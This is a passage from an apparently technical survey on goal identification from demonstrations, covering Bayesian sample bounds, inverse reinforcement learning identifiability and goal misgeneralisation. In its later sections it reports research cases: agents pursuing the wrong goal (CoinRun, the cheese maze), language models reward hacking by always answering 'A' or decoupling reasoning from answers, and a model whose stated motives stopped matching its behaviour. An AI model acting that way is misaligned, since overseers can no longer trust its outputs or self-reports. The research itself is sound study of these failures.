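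So the true number is between 104 and 287, and this case is small enough to calculate it directly. The best learner first gets its chance of error below 5% at 188 tickets. The upper and lower bounds both grow in proportion to $1/h^2$, so the number needed depends on the nearest rival whatever method is used.

### Starting odds against the intended goal

A learner may initially favour the rival, for instance because it is simpler. With flawless labels this hardly matters, because one disputed ticket rules out the rival whatever the starting odds, and 149 tickets have a 95% chance of including at least one disputed ticket.

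With 10% errors, the learner needs enough evidence to overcome its initial preference. A disputed ticket now multiplies or divides the odds by 9, and the KL divergence, the average gain in the log odds, is about 0.035 per ticket. Canceling odds of 10 to 1 against the intended rule therefore takes about 66 tickets on average, and canceling odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about 197. These averages don't guarantee that the learner will choose the intended rule. At 10 to 1, a lead of one correct label is no longer enough, since it multiplies the odds by only 9, so the learner needs a lead of at least two. To keep its chance of wrongly choosing the keyword rule below 5%, it now needs about 350 tickets, up from 188.

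The number of extra demonstrations a prior requires can also depend on which hypothesis it disfavours. Pensia and colleagues show this with one hypothesis under which an event never happens and another under which it happens with a small probability. Suppose the learner is deciding whether an employee escalates tickets to her manager "never" or "on 2% of tickets". If it starts at 1,000 to 1 against "2%", a single escalation still rules out "never", and 149 tickets will probably include one if the 2% rate is correct. If it starts at 1,000 to 1 against "never", only tickets without an escalation can support "never", and each multiplies the odds in its favour by just 1/0.98, so the learner needs 342 of them to reach even odds.

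The prior matters less when the tolerated error is very small. Pensia and colleagues find that once the tolerated error is below the square of the less likely hypothesis's prior probability, the prior changes the number of demonstrations needed by at most a constant factor. But if a hypothesis has a prior of exactly zero, no evidence can raise its probability.

### When the intended goal is missing from the list

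Leaving a goal off the list has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives conditions under which the learner's beliefs then settle on the candidates closest to the truth in KL divergence. For a finite list, this follows from the law of large numbers if one candidate is closest and its divergence is finite. It can fail for infinite classes, and *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that further assumptions are needed.

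Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the employee's rule also requires a paid account, but the learner considers only "cannot use the service" and the keyword rule. Out of 1,000 tickets, 100 come from customers who cannot use the service, and 60 of those customers have paid accounts. The "cannot use the service" rule then differs from her rule on 40 tickets. The keyword rule differs on about 50, if paying and non-paying customers use the keywords equally often. With enough tickets, the learner becomes almost certain of the "cannot use the service" rule, even though it is wrong on 4% of tickets.

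If the learner had assumed that the labels were flawless, the tickets would eventually have eliminated both candidates, which would have signalled a problem. A learner that allows for errors does not get this signal. If her true error rate is 10%, the best candidate disagrees with 13.2% of the labels, and the learner may slightly overestimate her error rate.

The candidate closest in KL divergence may also cost more to act on. At the earlier prices, a candidate that misses 10 urgent tickets per 1,000 costs 20,000 euros, and one that raises 40 false alarms costs 400 euros. The learner selects the first because that candidate disagrees with fewer labels.

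### Stopping before only one candidate is left

Many uses of a goal don't require identifying it exactly, because an input is settled once the remaining candidate goals agree on it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the median test input was settled after 7 to 21 demonstrations, depending on the type of rule, and the median rule was settled after 14 to 52.

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, built a system that answers only when every mapping that fits its training examples gives the same output, and otherwise replies "don't know". It learns to translate questions into database terms. Given translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", it can work out "area of Ohio" by adding the last two and subtracting the first. It can do this without determining which word contributes which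 term, because every mapping that fits the three examples gives the same result. If the true mapping is in the hypothesis class and the examples are correct, every answer is right, even when new questions are very different from the training examples. On a standard set of geography questions, where the method's assumptions did not fully hold, its answers were still all correct, and it recovered the full translation for 59% of questions.

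To tolerate up to $k$ wrong labels, the learner keeps every candidate that disagrees with at most $k$ labels and answers only where all of those candidates agree. A larger $k$ leaves more candidates, so the learner can answer fewer inputs. Without such a limit on errors, the learner can take a weighted vote. The method in *Generalization bounds for averaged classifiers* gives more weight to hypotheses that fit the data better and abstains when the vote is close. When it answers, it very probably matches the vote that would result from weighting each hypothesis by its true error rate. That answer can still be wrong, so the guarantee is weaker than the one from unanimity.

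A learner that only has to choose an action may be able to ignore some near alternatives. *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems* (Park and Lee, 2026) works out how fast expected regret can fall when the lists of goals and actions are finite. The chance of misidentifying the goal falls at a rate given by the smallest Chernoff information between any two candidates. The rate for regret depends only on sets of candidates that have no best action in common. Suppose the company uses the tickets only to decide whether to staff a night shift. Staffing the shift is best under both the intended rule and the keyword rule. It is not best under a third candidate, which disagrees with each of the others on at least 18% of tickets. With 10% label errors, the chance of picking the wrong rule eventually falls by about 0.8% with each ticket, while the expected loss from the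 staffing decision falls by at least 7%. Sometimes any two of three goals share a best action, but no action is best for all three. The learner then only has to rule out one of the three.

For tasks with many steps, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a stopping rule. Demonstrations are sufficient when

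$$P(\text{regret} \le \varepsilon \mid \text{demonstrations}) \ge \alpha,$$

so a robot may stop while many reward functions remain plausible, as long as its current policy does well under nearly all of them. To check this, the robot draws a large sample of reward functions in proportion to their plausibility given the demonstrations. It calculates its regret under each one, on a scale where 0 is optimal behaviour and 1 is no better than acting at random, and finds a level that a fraction $\alpha$ of the results do not exceed. It then raises this level slightly to allow for sampling error, and stops asking for demonstrations if the result is still at most $\varepsilon$.

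In a simulated grid of 25 squares with four kinds of terrain, this estimated limit fell close to zero within five or six demonstrations, and it was almost always above the true regret. But the calculation assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the robot already knows. If the demonstrator also cares about something outside those features, the robot may stop too early, because it measures its regret only under rewards that omit it.

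## Which goals stay indistinguishable however many demonstrations there are?

No number of demonstrations can rule out a rival goal that prescribes the same behaviour as the intended goal in every situation the demonstrations could show. Such a rival is harmless while the learner stays in those situations. But when a demonstrator plans over many steps, two goals can prescribe identical behaviour in one environment and opposite behaviour in another.

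### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The standard model of a task with many steps is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every current state and action. A reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the points earned by taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later points count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. It is optimal if it maximises the expected value of

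$$R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \cdots$$

Suppose the software company has a north office and a south office, with a company flat beside each. Every evening an employee takes either the bus to the northern flat or the tram to the southern one, and the next day she works at the office beside that flat. The state is the office where she is today, and the actions are taking the bus and taking the tram. The discount factor is 0.5 per day, to keep the arithmetic short.

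Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward behind a demonstrated policy, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised the rewards that make a given policy optimal. There are always many, including the constant reward. If the employee earns the same points whatever she does, every policy is optimal, including taking the bus every evening. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Ng and Russell chose the reward that separates the observed policy from the others as much as possible. This excludes the constant reward, but nothing in the demonstrations supports the choice.

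### The bus or the office

Suppose the employee takes the bus every evening. She may like the bus or the north office. Let the bus reward give 1 point per ride and the office reward give 2 points per day at the north office.

Under the bus reward, choosing the bus over the tram earns 1 extra point now and changes nothing later. Under the office reward, it earns 2 extra points tomorrow, which are worth 1 point today. Both rewards therefore give her an equally strong reason to take the bus at either office, so no number of demonstrations would distinguish them.

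Suppose the bus and the tram swap routes. If she likes the bus, she keeps taking it and works in the south, but if she likes the north office, she takes the tram every evening. A learner that inferred the wrong reward would get every choice wrong.

The two rewards are related by potential shaping, which changes a reward as follows:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

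Here $T$ is the transition probabilities, and $v$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The added term subtracts an amount for reaching a state and adds it back, equally discounted, on the next step. Over the whole future, everything in the added term cancels except $v(s_0)$, and the demonstrator cannot affect her starting state. With $v = 2$ for the north office and 0 for the south, the bus reward becomes the office reward. At the north office, for example, the reward is $1 + 2 - 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ for the bus and $0 + 2 - 0 = 2$ for the tram.

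In 1999, Ng and his co-authors introduced potential shaping and proved that it preserves the optimal policies in every environment. That guarantee requires the added term to depend on the state the demonstrator actually reaches. The office reward doesn't meet this condition after the swap, because its points are calculated as if the bus went north.

### What a noisy demonstrator reveals

A demonstrator who sometimes takes the worse option gives the learner more to work with. In a common model of such a person, the probability of each action is

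$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The temperature $\lambda$ sets how random the choices are. At a temperature of 1, an advantage of 1 point makes the employee take the bus on 73% of evenings. An advantage of 3 points would make it 95%, so the frequencies reveal how strong her preference is. Someone who always takes the best action reveals only which action that is.

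Multiplying the reward and the temperature by the same positive number leaves every action probability unchanged, so a learner that doesn't know the temperature cannot distinguish a preference worth 1 point at a temperature of 1 from one worth 10 points at a temperature of 10. This rarely matters, since rescaling a reward doesn't change which policies are better than others. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that assuming the wrong temperature only rescales the inferred reward, and that no other error in the model of the demonstrator is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of policies.

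When the temperature is known, Cao and colleagues give a formula for every reward that fits a noisy policy:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Each choice of $v$ gives exactly one reward, and $v(s)$ is the value the demonstrator places on being in state $s$. Her behaviour does not constrain $v$. The formula gives the bus reward if $v$ is 2.63 at both offices, and the office reward if $v$ is 4.63 in the north and 2.63 in the south. With 100 states and 5 actions there are 500 unknown rewards, but the policy determines only 400 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to one, which leaves the 100 values of $v$ undetermined.

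Cao and colleagues point out that many methods tacitly assume a constant $v$, and so treat the demonstrator as if she ignored the future. Someone who applied such a method to the employee would conclude that she likes the bus.

### What the remaining ambiguity allows

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compare what a data source leaves undetermined about the reward with what must be known for a particular use. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result. The table combines their findings with those of Skalse and Abate, for unlimited demonstrations and a correct model of the demonstrator. When several actions tie for best, the perfect demonstrator in the table takes each of them some of the time.

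| Use of the inferred reward | Perfect demonstrator | Noisy demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Find a best policy in the same environment | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Rank all policies in the same environment | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Find a best policy after the transitions or the discount factor change | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The ranking matters because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy. If a taxi were a third option, an employee who always took the bus would not reveal whether she preferred the taxi or the tram. A learner that sometimes failed to choose the bus would then have to guess which of the other two she preferred.

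The failure in the last row can be extreme. Skalse and Abate give the example of a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up to the right, or diagonally down to the right. Suppose one reward gives 3 points for landing directly to the right and nothing for landing diagonally, while another takes away 3 points for landing directly to the right and gives 3 for either diagonal. Both average 1 point per attempt, so the robot behaves identically under them. If the floor stops being slippery, moving right earns 3 points under the first reward and loses 3 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that even when the transitions change in only one state, some rewards that fit the old behaviour are as far apart in the new environment as their measure allows.

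This theorem applies to rewards that can depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. If rewards can't depend on the next state, the grid example no longer works, but the bus example still does. The theorem also covers every possible reward, including contrived ones. A learner that prefers simple rewards may still do well if the true reward is probably simple and the simple rewards that fit the behaviour also agree in the new environment. In the employee example, "likes the bus" and "likes the north office" are both simple and fit the behaviour, but they disagree in the new environment.

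### Other environments, discount factors and deadlines

The demonstrations separate the bus reward from the office reward once they include evenings after the routes swap. Cao and colleagues prove a general version for noisy demonstrators with a known temperature. Two environments determine the reward, up to an added constant, unless two non-constant functions $v$, one for each environment, would change the reward by exactly the same amounts. The result also assumes that the reward is the same in both environments. If the new bus route is more crowded, her reasons may have changed along with the transitions. If no reward fits both sets of behaviour, the learner can tell that an assumption is wrong.

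Demonstrations from someone with a different discount factor can also distinguish the two rewards. A more patient colleague with the same preferences takes the bus as often as she does under the bus reward, but more often under the office reward, because being at the office tomorrow counts for more. The number of demonstrations needed depends on how much the discount factors differ. With the counts below, a learner that starts with equal probability on the two rewards has about a 5% chance of choosing the wrong one.

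| What changes | Bus rides if she likes the bus | Bus rides if she likes the north office | Evenings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The routes swap | 73% | 27% | 11 |
| Discount factor 0.8 instead of 0.5 | 73% | 83% | roughly 180 |
| Discount factor 0.51 instead of 0.5 | 73.1% | 73.5% | roughly 140,000 |

If the demonstrators are perfect rather than noisy, changing the discount factor has no effect here, because they take the bus every evening under either reward. Other environments still help. Cao and colleagues report earlier work by Amin and Singh in which suitably chosen environments determine a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and an added constant. (Choosing those environments well is a problem in active learning.)

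A deadline can also distinguish these goals. On the last evening of her contract, the employee's choice no longer affects where she works. If she likes the bus, she still takes it with probability 73%, but if she only likes the north office, she is indifferent. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kim, Shiragur and colleagues analysed when noisy demonstrations with a deadline identify the reward in environments without randomness. Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random transitions. When transitions are not random, one sufficient condition is that the demonstrator can stay in her starting state and can reach every other state within $k$ steps. A horizon of $k+1$ steps then determines the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward doesn't change over time and the learner knows the final state's value. The employee meets this condition with a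 horizon of two evenings.

Whatever the deadline, demonstrations can't reveal preferences about things the demonstrator cannot influence. If a rota forces her to alternate between day and night shifts, her choices can't show which shift she prefers. Adding $c$ points to every day shift and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every night shift would leave her choices unchanged.

The learner can also restrict its hypothesis class by assuming that she cares only about where she works, not how she gets there. Under that assumption, her taking the bus 73% of the time implies that a day in the north is worth exactly 2 points more than a day in the south. Cao and colleagues show when this restriction is enough in general. But if she does like the bus, the learner has excluded the right answer and can't detect the mistake from her behaviour before the swap.

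### Working with every reward that fits

When no second environment is available, the learner can keep the feasible reward set, which contains every reward consistent with the demonstrations. For a perfect demonstrator with policy $\pi_E$, this is

$$\{\, R : J^{*}(R) - J^{\pi_E}(R) = 0 \,\},$$

where $J^{\pi_E}(R)$ is the total that her policy earns under $R$ and $J^{*}(R)$ is the most that any policy could earn. For small environments, known methods estimate this set from a number of samples that grows at most with the square of the number of states.

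Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that no method can estimate the set efficiently when there are very many states, even if the rewards and transitions are weighted sums of known features. They therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a score. The difference $J^{*}(R) - J^{\pi_E}(R)$ measures how badly a reward fits, and the learner estimates it for any reward that somebody proposes. With $H$ steps, $S$ states, $A$ actions, accuracy $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\eta$, the number of samples they need is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

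$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\left(S + \ln\tfrac{1}{\eta}\right) \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{H^5 m}{\varepsilon^2}\left(m + \ln\tfrac{1}{\eta}\right).$$

The expression on the right applies when $m$ known features describe the environment, and it doesn't depend on the number of states. For ten steps, a million states, five actions and twenty features, it is roughly a hundred million times smaller than the expression on the left. These samples are observations of how the environment responds to actions, not demonstrations. The score also doesn't reduce the ambiguity, and the constant reward always fits perfectly.

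A learner may have to act while several rewards still fit the demonstrations. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the action or policy whose worst-case loss across those rewards is smallest. Suppose the learner must choose the employee's transport after the routes swap, and that only the bus reward and the office reward remain. Always choosing the bus loses nothing if she likes the bus and 2 points in total if she likes the north office. Always choosing the tram reverses these losses. Tossing a coin every evening loses 1 point on average either way, and no policy has a smaller worst case. Lazzati and Metelli use this unavoidable loss to measure how uninformative the data are for the task. If it is too large, the learner needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

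Preparing for the worst case can make a learner too cautious, and the calculation is often hard. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli instead average the rewards in a bounded part of the feasible set, derive a formula for that average, and plan with it. The average depends on how the learner weights the rewards. They show that spreading the weight evenly over all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more probable than others before the learner has seen any demonstrations, and they use a weighting that makes all policies equally probable. For the employee, averaging the bus and office rewards with equal weight gives a tie between the bus and the tram.

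More demonstrators can also shrink the feasible set, even if none of them is perfect. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) limit how far each demonstrator's behaviour can fall short of the best, and keep only the rewards under which everybody is within their limit. They assume that all the demonstrators share a goal, unlike in a mixture, where unlabelled demonstrations come from people who want different things. A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if they spend enough time on state-action pairs that nobody has shown before and their limit is tight enough. Suppose earlier demonstrators covered 20 pairs and the new one spends 10% of their time on other pairs. With rewards scaled to sum to 1, a limit below 0.1/20, or 0.005, is tight enough.

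Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that a learner can recover the rewards that fit an optimal policy from several imperfect demonstrators, even when none of them is close to optimal. The demonstrators' combined constraints only have to exclude every reward under which that policy would do badly. Constant rewards still satisfy the constraints, so the learner needs another rule to remove them. More importantly, somebody has to supply the limits, and a limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward.

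### Preferences or irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot supply such limits. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy and so contains all of the person's skill and biases. A learner observes only the policy $p(R)$. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, so a learner that knows nothing about the planner learns nothing about the reward.

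At least three degenerate explanations fit the employee's bus rides. She may have no preferences and a planner that always outputs "bus". She may value taking the bus for its own sake and always choose the action with the highest immediate reward. Or she may hate taking the bus and always choose the action with the lowest reward. Swapping the routes doesn't rule these out, because the same three explanations can be built for whatever she does in every environment. All of them predict her behaviour perfectly, so a learner can ignore the problem if it only has to imitate her, but not if it is supposed to make better choices for her than she makes herself.

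Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the behaviour can be used to generate the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. A short program can also turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so those pairs are almost as simple as any explanation can be. The planner and reward that people would consider reasonable are probably more complex, because they have to specify every human bias in detail, including, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

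The claim that the reasonable pair is more complex is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. The whole argument also assumes a programming language in which the reasonable pair doesn't happen to have a very short description. But one result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a planner and reward fit the behaviour, so do the opposite reward and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before using it. Reversing two signs adds almost nothing to the length of a program, so a learner can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it, even if human psychology turns out to be simple.

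Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People routinely agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which go beyond simplicity. A fairly weak one may be enough for some purposes. Suppose the learner uses a variant of the noisy model above, in which the demonstrator rates each action as if she would choose perfectly from then on. Skalse and Abate prove that this learner will still find the best policies in the same environment if the real demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact pattern of her mistakes. The original model lacks this guarantee because it allows a worse action to be more frequent than the best one. The assumption that the best actions are the most frequent rules out the employee who hates the bus and nearly always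 takes it.

The inference fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If the employee would be better off on the tram but takes the bus most evenings out of habit, the learner will conclude that the bus is better for her. Researchers have responded by modelling particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, or by learning from data how the demonstrator plans. Skalse and Abate report experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model of the demonstrator led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. They also report that Shah and colleagues (2019), who tried to learn how the demonstrator plans, met significant practical difficulties.

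The learner could also ask the employee whether she likes the bus. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's accounts of their own values change with details as small as the order of the questions. Her answer is also behaviour, so the learner must assume something about how her answers relate to what she wants. But the assumption that people usually report their preferences truthfully is easier to defend than a complete theory of human error, and it is enough to rule out the possibility that she secretly hates the bus.

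## What if the demonstrations never show the cases where two goals differ?

Suppose the software company collects its tickets through a web form. Customers who cannot use the service have to tick a box that adds the word "outage" to their message, and nobody else's message happens to contain "down" or "outage". The intended rule and the keyword rule then give every ticket from the form the same label. Later the company starts accepting emails, and the two rules disagree on 2% of those. If $g$ is the intended goal and $h$ is the rival,

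$$P_{\text{demo}}\big(g(x) \neq h(x)\big) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{use}}\big(g(x) \neq h(x)\big) > 0.$$

The first probability is over the cases in the demonstrations, and the second is over the cases the learner encounters in use. The chance that $n$ demonstrations all fail to rule out the rival is $(1-0)^n$, which is 1 for every $n$. A million more tickets from the form would not help the learner choose between the rules, but 149 labelled emails probably would.

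The bus example has a similar gap. Until the routes changed, the employee's choices could not show whether she liked the bus. The ticket learner's task is easier because it only has to copy labels, not work out the reasons for them. But it still has to label the emails, and a trained network's output doesn't show when the training data left the answer open. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the data fit several solutions that behave differently in use. They call it goal misgeneralisation when a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

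### When the informative cases are rare

Often the demonstrations do include informative cases, but very few. If a fraction $p$ of them are informative, the earlier formula for flawless labels gives about $3/p$ demonstrations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The exact numbers are 299 demonstrations when 1% are informative and 2,995 when 0.1% are.

These counts suit a learner that discards a rule after a single conflict. Training a neural network instead adjusts its weights to raise an average score, and in practice stops a little short of the best possible one. A network that follows the rival on 0.1% of cases loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Collecting more data of the same kind increases the number of informative cases but not their share of the average.

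*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) turns this into a theorem about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In one of the paper's games, a mouse should find the cheese in a maze, but in most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a near rival. Suppose the total reward in any maze is between 0 and 1, the share of training mazes that distinguish the two goals is $\alpha$, and training accepts any agent whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. An agent that always goes to the corner loses nothing in the mazes that don't distinguish the goals and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training may therefore accept it. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but not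 that it is likely, because agents that go for the cheese are acceptable too.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of mazes that distinguished the two goals from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, the mouse kept favouring the corner until about 10% of mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, but only 1% in a third game, in which the cheese usually lay on a dish. The agents drew new mazes throughout training, so they had far more chances to encounter an informative one than the formula above requires.

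A different training method lowered these thresholds. An adversary looks for mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, and the agent then practises on those. A mouse that ignores the cheese does badly in mazes where the cheese has moved, so those mazes come up more often. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when 1% of the training mazes distinguished the two goals, and some worked with fewer. But the adversary has to find such mazes first, so when the training data contained none, the method worked only if the adversary could create them by moving the cheese. In the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best achievable score from the agent's past results, which were rarely good in the levels that distinguished the goals.

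### Robots and language models in recent experiments

Vision-language-action models control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on tasks whose training scenes always had the requested object in the same place. When that object switched places with another, five models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the old place. The sixth, $\pi_{0.5}$, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

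They also left a scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. Three models still went where the scene's usual task would have taken them. The other three, all from the $\pi$ family, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in its own training scene. The training data fit both "do what is usual in this scene" and "go where this object usually is", and different models learned different rules.

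$\pi_{0.5}$ could locate moved objects but often failed to reach them. When Zhang and colleagues moved a wine bottle, attention from the model's internal representation of the bottle's name to the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. They then blocked each of two routes from the instruction to the arm. On a stricter count of successful reaches, blocking the route through the image cut them from 29 in 200 to none, while blocking the direct route, which bypasses the image, raised them to 64. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked, so a test in familiar scenes would hardly have shown that this route was harmful. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one while the robot runs, without retraining, raised task success on a benchmark of moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%.

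In familiar scenes, a robot can also seem to follow instructions that it does not need. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that received them. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), $\pi_{0.5}$ completed a task in 96.7% of 30 trials when told *not* to do it, compared with a baseline of 86.7%. This result is consistent with the experiments with moved objects, because the negated instruction still names the familiar object.

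Language models show the same failure when a correct reward fits two rules. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always made option A correct during training, so both solving the problem and choosing A earned the reward. They then tested the models with the correct answers in random positions. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. Many models could still do the mathematics. According to a second model used as a judge, Qwen2.5-3B reached the right answer in its reasoning but then chose a wrong option on 66% of questions. An automatic check of the final number in the reasoning put this at 19%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. When the same model was trained with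 shuffled answers, the rate was at most 6% by either measure. Further training with shuffled answers fixed some models, but others still favoured A, especially on questions about other subjects.

A wrong rule can also go unnoticed when the final answer stays right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a language-model agent on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running code helps. In one experiment, they added a meaningless tag that looked like a web index entry to every factual question. When they later added the tag to simple mathematics problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so anyone who checked only the answers would have seen little difference. Penalising each tool call that a judge model labelled unnecessary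 removed the effect.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a fictional charter or by minimizing cost. The model first reads a large set of documents about dispatchers who act on one of these motives, a stage called midtraining. It then trains on 8,192 demonstrations in which both motives lead to the same crew. On new cases where the motives conflict, the model midtrained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model midtrained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

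Replacing 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with examples of the opposite motive brought these figures down to 13% and 46%. Baines and colleagues see this as a weakness of midtraining, which had used 190 million tokens (short pieces of text) to instil the original motive. But the change is a reasonable response to the evidence. All the informative demonstrations favoured the opposite motive, and even a learner that expects 10% of labels to be wrong should multiply the odds of that motive by 9 for each one. A developer should worry, though, that the 164 examples might be mistakes. After the switch, the model prepared with charter documents still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its motives would not have revealed the change.

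### The experiments that defined the problem

Researchers had described parts of this problem for years before D'Amour, Heller and colleagues measured it in systems close to commercial use in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained the same image classifier 50 times on the same photographs and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the 50 networks averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's ordinary test score was almost no help in predicting how well it would do on the altered images.

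D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. The 100 resulting models all rated the similarity of two sentences much as humans did, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then measured how strongly each model associated occupations with women or men. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

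If the training data had favoured a shortcut, every run should have learned it. Runs that score equally well and then diverge show that the data did not determine which solution the model would learn. In *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), D'Amour conjectured that the real range of equally good models is much larger, since developers can change many settings besides the seed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) finds the problem still unresolved in medical imaging, where differences between seeds mean that more evidence is needed to claim that one model beats another.

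However, comparing seeds does not catch every case. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found agents that learned the wrong goal consistently across seeds. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

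To test what the agent was aiming for, researchers made the end wall permeable. In 114 trials, the agent ran through the wall every time it reached it, so "move right" described its behaviour better than "go to the wall". The part of the network that estimates future reward had learned something different, and gave its highest values just before the wall.

The score alone makes this failure look milder than it is. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because most of the coins were already on the agents' path.

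Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Varying the goal's position only slightly helped less. In a maze game with cheese in the top right corner, they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, and the agents kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, collected further cases. In one, an agent gains reward for collecting apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present, and then let it play for 200. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had seen periods without monsters and didn't make this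 mistake. The example also shows that an agent can fail to learn the intended goal even when its experience contains evidence about it. The agent trained on short episodes had earned rewards for apples and never for a shield, but its preference for shields reduced its reward too little for training to remove it.

### What decides between the tied goals

If the data do not favour either goal, something about the learner has to, and researchers call this its inductive bias. A small calculation shows how ordinary training can produce such a bias. Suppose a network adds up evidence from two cues, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that always agree in training. Its score is

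$$a\,w_1 x_1 + b\,w_2 x_2,$$

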